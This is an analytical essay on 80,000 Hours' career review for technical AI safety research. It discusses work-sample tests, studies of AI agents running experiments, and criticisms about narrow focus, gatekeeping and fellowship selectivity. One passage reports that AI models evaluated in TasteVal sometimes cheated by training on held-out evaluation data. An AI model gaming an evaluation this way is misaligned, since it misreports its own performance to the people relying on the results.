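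The evidence also comes from employers who set the task and scored the result. Readers who test themselves choose their own paper and decide whether their results are close enough. Many won't do even that, because both tests are worded as questions about what they *could* do, and Jones added "hypothetically!". Someone who only imagines fixing PyTorch is predicting their own ability rather than producing a sample of their work. The exercise would be closer to what the psychologists studied if readers chose the paper and the standard of success in advance and asked someone else to judge the result. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* also notes that few studies have looked at how software employers apply these principles.

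### When AI writes the code

All three tests are older than the AI agents that now write much of the code in AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured research taste with an agent doing the programming. It divided research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and tested only the last two. On each of eight machine learning tasks, a "Researcher" described experiments in words, and an AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported back. The Researcher was either another AI model or one of 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Every Researcher had the same coding agent and up to 40 hours on one high-end AI chip.

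At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the standard. The top model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient, typically reaching the same score with less than half the computing time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead is fairly clear, but the size of that lead is uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems and chose tasks for their quick feedback and easily checked results, both of which much safety research lacks.

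People still seem to be ahead at coming up with specific research ideas. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found that AI agents matched the broad directions of human research but fell well short on concrete approaches. However, they compared the agents' ideas with what people went on to publish, so a good proposal that nobody pursued would have scored badly. The ability to judge proposals is also hard to test, because experts disagree. For a separate benchmark, TASTE, Anthropic collected experienced safety researchers' choices between 92 pairs of proposals, and estimated that other researchers would agree with those choices only 77% of the time.

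None of the three employers said in their original posts whether applicants may use AI, so we can only infer what the tests now measure. With a good agent, a reader might reproduce a typical paper in far less than a few hundred hours while learning little about their own programming. They would learn more about whether they can spot an agent's mistakes. When Jaffe and Sherburn checked models for cheating, the most common violation was training on data set aside for checking results, although they found no cheating in the newest models' final submissions. A reader who misses an error like that may wrongly believe they have reproduced a paper. Doing the work without AI still tests coding skill, but the job may now require less of it.

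Readers could also borrow the TasteVal set-up by leaving the code to an agent, choosing the experiments themselves and writing down beforehand what each possible result would mean. This would be a work sample of designing and interpreting experiments, but it wouldn't test whether they can choose a problem worth solving. None of the career review's practical tests for empirical researchers tests that either.

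Employers' statements suggest that engineers still matter. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind described to Wiblin more demand for software engineering relative to machine learning research, because adding safety features to Gemini models means working within hundreds of interacting constraints. Conceptual ability and research taste still mattered. When Google DeepMind advertised for a new team using interpretability to make its products safer, its ideal candidate had machine learning engineering experience. ARC still looks mainly for theorists and treats practical machine learning as a bonus. It is also taking expressions of interest from engineers who would use AI to automate its research, though it has no firm plans to hire them.

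## Whether the tests are too narrow or keep people out

Critics have accused 80,000 Hours of covering too few kinds of job, relying on signals that miss able people with unusual backgrounds, demoralising its readers, and acting as a gatekeeper to the field. Hardly any of them were writing about the career review. The older critics were discussing the organisation's advice in general, and the more recent ones were discussing how AI safety organisations train and hire people, so their complaints could be right about those subjects but wrong about the review.

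### Too few kinds of job

In late 2018, a few months after 80,000 Hours published its list of priority paths, a reader posted a long complaint on the EA Forum about 80,000 Hours in general. The reader found the website vague about what different jobs require and almost useless on backup plans, which most people who aim for very competitive careers end up needing. The reader also said that some pages contradicted each other, that few made clear whom they were for, and that many of the reader's friends came away feeling "demoralized, alienated, and hopeless".

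80,000 Hours replied that it had chosen to help a smaller number of people fill the most serious skill shortages in the problems it considered most pressing. The broader alternative was to offer careers advice to a large share of graduates, whether or not they suited its top priorities. 80,000 Hours thought the pressing problems mostly needed a small number of people in key roles, and it found a few important career changes easier to bring about and track than many small ones. It added that nobody else was doing the narrower work, whereas plenty of people gave general careers advice.

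80,000 Hours conceded that its career quiz was out of date, that it had left up advice it no longer believed, and that it had not yet made clear that its focus had narrowed. But it said it lacked the staff to serve both audiences well. People in a great position to enter its priority paths had complained that the advice was too simplistic and said they had stopped reading. 80,000 Hours also thought that more kinds of people could enter those paths than the critic supposed. The critic accepted the narrower focus as reasonable and mainly wanted people to stop recommending the site to every newcomer.

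80,000 Hours later published similar criticism of itself in *Anonymous contributors answer* (February 2020), for which it asked people whose work it admired to name its biggest flaws. Many of them shared its priorities, so they aren't representative of its readers or its critics. One said it had gone too far towards treating only about ten careers as legitimate, and would rather it had started from everything needed to build AI safely, including managers, communicators and people in government. Yet the same contributor thought that anyone who could plausibly do technical safety research well should do it. The criticism is therefore of what 80,000 Hours published around the career review, and doesn't challenge the review's own recommendation.

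The organisation has since narrowed its focus further. In a review of its work from 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that it was "focusing harder on making AGI go well". AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

80,000 Hours can reasonably leave other careers out of a review of one, and it tells readers who would be a better fit for something else that they should probably do that. The criticism applies more to the field's training programmes. In August 2025, a graduate of a selective fellowship for people not yet at university argued that these programmes favour researchers, although most leaders in the field thought other roles were harder to fill. The graduate had spent about 30 hours on the question, talking to people in the field, and counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, of which only three were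 for non-researchers. The graduate argued that, as a result, many people now running organisations or working on policy got in by being good at research, while people with more talent for those jobs were screened out on research ability.

Some readers with hiring experience disagreed. One said they would choose a researcher who had moved into management over an experienced manager with no technical background, because a researcher can learn to manage people but a manager would find it very hard to learn enough to set technical priorities. A mathematician who had taught non-technical staff at an effective altruism organisation said that all of them dropped out.

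Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, supports part of the argument. Zurek gathered the posts and documents on hiring from roughly the previous three years, talked to several people in the field and drew on five interviews with senior operations staff. Zurek found good routes into the field for junior researchers, with 2,000 to 2,500 people due to finish research fellowships in 2026, but shortages of senior researchers, operations staff and grantmakers. Zurek had been in the field for four months and warned that much of the evidence came from a few organisations that publish a lot.

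The career review does have a gap for one of these scarce roles, the research manager, who supports and supervises other people's research. According to Zurek, research managers are particularly hard to find and don't need to be great researchers themselves. Although the 2023 split by role gave engineers and theorists their own tests, someone who would make a good research manager but a mediocre researcher still has none. The nearest is the test for research leads, which concerns publications and PhD admission.

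### Able people with unusual histories

The PhD admission test is bound to rule out some people who are suited to the research, but the employers' tests that Hilton added in 2023 give engineers another way to judge their fit. On paper, the rewrite answers this criticism better than any other.

Passing an engineering test may not be enough to get hired, though. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. He concluded that organisations have too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they look for recruits who need little supervision. The evidence they trust most, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications, is having worked with the person or a strong recommendation from a colleague who has. Generic academic references carry little weight because, as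 one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

None of the career review's tests covers whether a respected safety researcher would vouch for the reader. Someone could reproduce a paper, fix a serious bug in PyTorch and still be unknown to everyone who is hiring. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025) quotes an independent researcher, Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a new team and found it "just so much easier" to take someone already known. Choosing known people saves employers time, but it also favours those who live near the field's centres or already have friends in it.

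Demand for juniors may also be shrinking. Teichman's interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. They found that experienced engineers notice when an AI agent has designed code badly, while juniors often accept the bad design. The role that Hilton said was open to people without PhDs is therefore becoming harder to enter without experience.

Experience from outside the field doesn't solve the problem either. In 2026, interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety and 7 people on the hiring side, and heard that employers often struggle to assess an outsider's record. Five of the seven on the hiring side described screening questions that rewarded going to the right events, taking part in known programmes or using the right vocabulary. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing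 a small team. Most of the professionals volunteered after reading the interviewers' first article, so people with a grievance were probably more likely to take part. Their backgrounds ranged from law and policy to health care. The interviews show that outsiders face obstacles in the field, but not that the career review's tests misjudge them.

MATS has the best data on whether signals like those in the review identify good researchers. Its *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The application data accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the differences in ratings in three successive cohorts of 57, 67 and 55 fellows. No single feature was a strong predictor in all three. Like the North Carolina study, this one covers only people who got in, so it probably understates how well applications can predict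 ratings.

The results for a standard coding test are more troubling. According to MATS (2026), an applicant who got in had outscored one who didn't between 70% and 78% of the time, but among those admitted, the scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. MATS's analyst recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. This doesn't discredit the test that Hilton took from Anthropic, because that test involves weeks of work on a library rather than a short coding exercise, and the mentors were judging research rather than engineering. It does suggest that once everyone can program competently, coding ability does little to predict who will do well at research. The publication record was the most consistent signal, which gives some support to the career review's use of early research output.

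### Who can afford to try

One of the anonymous contributors in 2020 said that 80,000 Hours was not "well designed for people from poor backgrounds", and that opening it up to them could be extremely valuable. This was about the organisation in general, and the contributor gave no details. The 2018 critic had objected more specifically to the fallback plans 80,000 Hours suggested, which were moving back in with parents or living on savings while sleeping on a friend's sofa. Many people have neither parents who could house them nor savings to live on.

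The career review's practical tests also favor people with more free time. A full-time student with family support could spend 300 hours reproducing a paper over a summer. Someone with a job and ten free hours a week would need about seven months. The tests don't require a rich family, but they measure available time as well as ability, and replacing a credential with a work sample doesn't remove that advantage. Location matters too, because 80,000 Hours says the jobs are mainly in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, although remote work is becoming more common.

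Paid training helps more than rewording the tests would, though only for people who are accepted. Three of the 18 professionals interviewed in 2026 had won a career transition grant or a paid fellowship. Three said they could afford the move themselves but knew others who couldn't. MATS says it welcomes talented people whom traditional routes may overlook, and about 75% of its fellows continue from its 12-week programme to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

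### Demoralised readers

Several people besides the 2018 critic thought that 80,000 Hours discouraged readers. A commenter on the critic's post said that local effective altruism groups sent new members to the website without any prior filtering, though most were unsuited to its priority paths, so it was no surprise if "a huge fraction" came away demoralised. One of the anonymous contributors knew competent people who donated a lot and took part in discussions but felt that the organisation was only for people "vastly more impressive than they are".

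80,000 Hours answered that nobody had enough evidence to say that a huge fraction of people were demoralised. It had several reports of people who were, and plenty from others who said it had made them more motivated and ambitious. It said the overall effect was hard to know.

That was a fair reply to the commenter, but it doesn't show that the problem is small. People who gave up after reading the site have little reason to write in. 80,000 Hours' current figures for its advising have the same weakness. *Talk through what's happening in AI*, the page where people apply for a call, reports that 95% of the people advised would recommend advising to a friend and 76% changed their plans to something with more impact. These figures leave out anyone who was turned down or never applied.

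The critics also did not separate discouraging advice from accurate advice. In its career review, 80,000 Hours warns that safety research jobs "can be very hard to get". A reader may find that disheartening and still be better off knowing it. The advice does harm when a reader wrongly concludes that they have no chance, or that being a poor fit for this job makes them less worthwhile.

In 2019, a writer who was about to join 80,000 Hours addressed the second mistake. Readers tend to imagine a single list of careers ranked by how much good they do, and to judge themselves by how high they get on it. The writer suggested that each person instead think of a personal list, containing only the careers open to them. This matches the idea of personal fit well, but readers will find it hard to keep in mind when they are told that a career "may be the best way for you to have a social impact" if it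 suits them.

Hilton gave engineers a separate test, which removed one needless reason for discouragement. The threshold for research leads remains, and nobody seems to have measured how readers respond to the test or the threshold.

### Whether 80,000 Hours is a gatekeeper

80,000 Hours doesn't hire for these jobs or choose who gets into the training programmes. It can keep people out only by persuading them not to apply, or by giving advice and introductions to others but not to them.

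The advice and introductions are worth having. 80,000 Hours says it made more than 1,500 introductions to hiring managers, funders and possible collaborators last year. Trusted recommendations matter a lot in this field, so an introduction could give someone an advantage. The organisation can't talk to everyone who applies for a call, and an automated system does part of the first review, using criteria developed from over 20,000 applications that staff had reviewed by hand. When the organisation is highly confident that the system's decisions match those of its staff, a decision can take effect without anyone looking at the application. Applicants can ask for another review.

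80,000 Hours has also changed whom it prefers to advise. In September 2026, on the page then titled *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, it said it was much more likely to accept people who had already engaged with its resources. By late November it was focusing on people who could make a big difference soon, which "often means at least 5 years of work experience". It still speaks to some students, but in the career review it continues to tell readers who want to become technical researchers that its team "probably wants to talk to you". That now looks too optimistic for a second-year undergraduate, who may take a rejection after such an invitation as a judgment of their ability. 80,000 Hours says that isn't what a rejection means, and it offers an AI advisor that anyone can use without applying.

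This means 80,000 Hours decides who gets its own help, but it is only loosely a gatekeeper for the field, because people can get jobs without contacting it. The training programmes have far more power over who enters. According to Zurek, MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety, and many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 804 of the 2,203 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort reached the stage where mentors choose, and 126 received offers. SPAR, a research programme that people can do remotely and part-time, is less selective.

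| Programme and group | Applicants | Offers | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026, everyone | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |
| MATS, chose empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| MATS, chose theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| SPAR, autumn 2025, applied to 1–2 projects | Not given | Not given | 13% |
| SPAR, autumn 2025, applied to 6–10 projects | Not given | Not given | 33% |

Applicants to MATS could choose several kinds of research, so the groups overlap. People who send ten applications may also be keener or better qualified, so the SPAR figures don't prove that the extra applications more than double anyone's chances.

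In summer 2022, MATS accepted about a third of its applicants, so a reader who failed the career review's tests might still have had a reasonable chance of getting in. Today most applicants will be rejected, including many who pass the tests, so there is a greater risk of encouraging people towards jobs they won't get.

Richard Ngo described that danger in *The career and the community* (2019). People in effective altruism had been saying that important work was "talent-constrained". Talented graduates took this to mean that jobs were waiting for them, couldn't find any and became disillusioned. Ngo had also expected getting into AI safety to be easy. Ngo didn't remember reading this in any 80,000 Hours article and had picked it up mostly from other students, so thought the responsibility lay with the movement more widely. Discouragement can spread the same way, since a student who hears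 from friends that only Stanford PhDs get in may never open the career review.

When a suitable person is put off applying, the loss to the field depends on who would take their place. MATS put 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026. If one of the 126 who got offers had never applied, someone from that list could probably have stepped in, and MATS's analyst thinks that fine distinctions among the strongest applicants are "largely guesswork". The field would have lost little, though the person who didn't apply might have missed out on a career. The field loses more when places stay empty. Zurek found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, and senior researchers are scarce everywhere. Putting off someone who could supervise five others is a much bigger loss than putting off another promising graduate.

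The career review should probably be more careful not to discourage experienced people and franker with students about their odds. It describes the bar for a top PhD but gives no acceptance rate for any programme students might apply to first.

### Vague standards and exclusive ones

A critic objected in 2018 that 80,000 Hours scored careers from 1 to 5 for ease of competition without explaining what the scores meant. The organisation replied that the score was only a summary, and that each career review discussed entry requirements and fit at more length. Others have objected that some standards are clear but too high for most people. Both complaints can be right, because unclear standards and overly high ones mislead different readers.

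If 80,000 Hours says only that readers need to be strong at maths, whether they think they qualify will depend on how confident or anxious they are. The organisation acknowledges on its advising page that gender, race and social background affect how willing people are to point out their own achievements. A vague standard makes this worse because it relies entirely on readers' opinions of themselves. A precise standard, such as a third-author paper at a major conference, is easier to check and to dispute.

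A precise cut-off is little use to people far from it, however. A master's student in Germany who wanted to do technical safety research wrote on the EA Forum that their university ranked between 126th and 150th in the world for computer science, and that the best one in Berlin, the main alternative, ranked 55th. 80,000 Hours' advice on getting into a PhD mostly assumed that readers were aiming for the top five, so the student couldn't tell whether good grades would be enough elsewhere or how much the ranking mattered. Moving the threshold to the top 10 or 20, as Hilton did, wouldn't have answered either question.

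A precise standard is more useful when readers also know its purpose and what happens to people who miss it. Jones's follow-up question for people who nearly met the standard did this for Anthropic's engineering test. MATS describes its ideal applicant, but urges people who don't meet every criterion to apply and mentions that several past fellows didn't expect to get in. 80,000 Hours could do the same for research leads by describing a few who would have failed the PhD admission test when they started, and what they did next.
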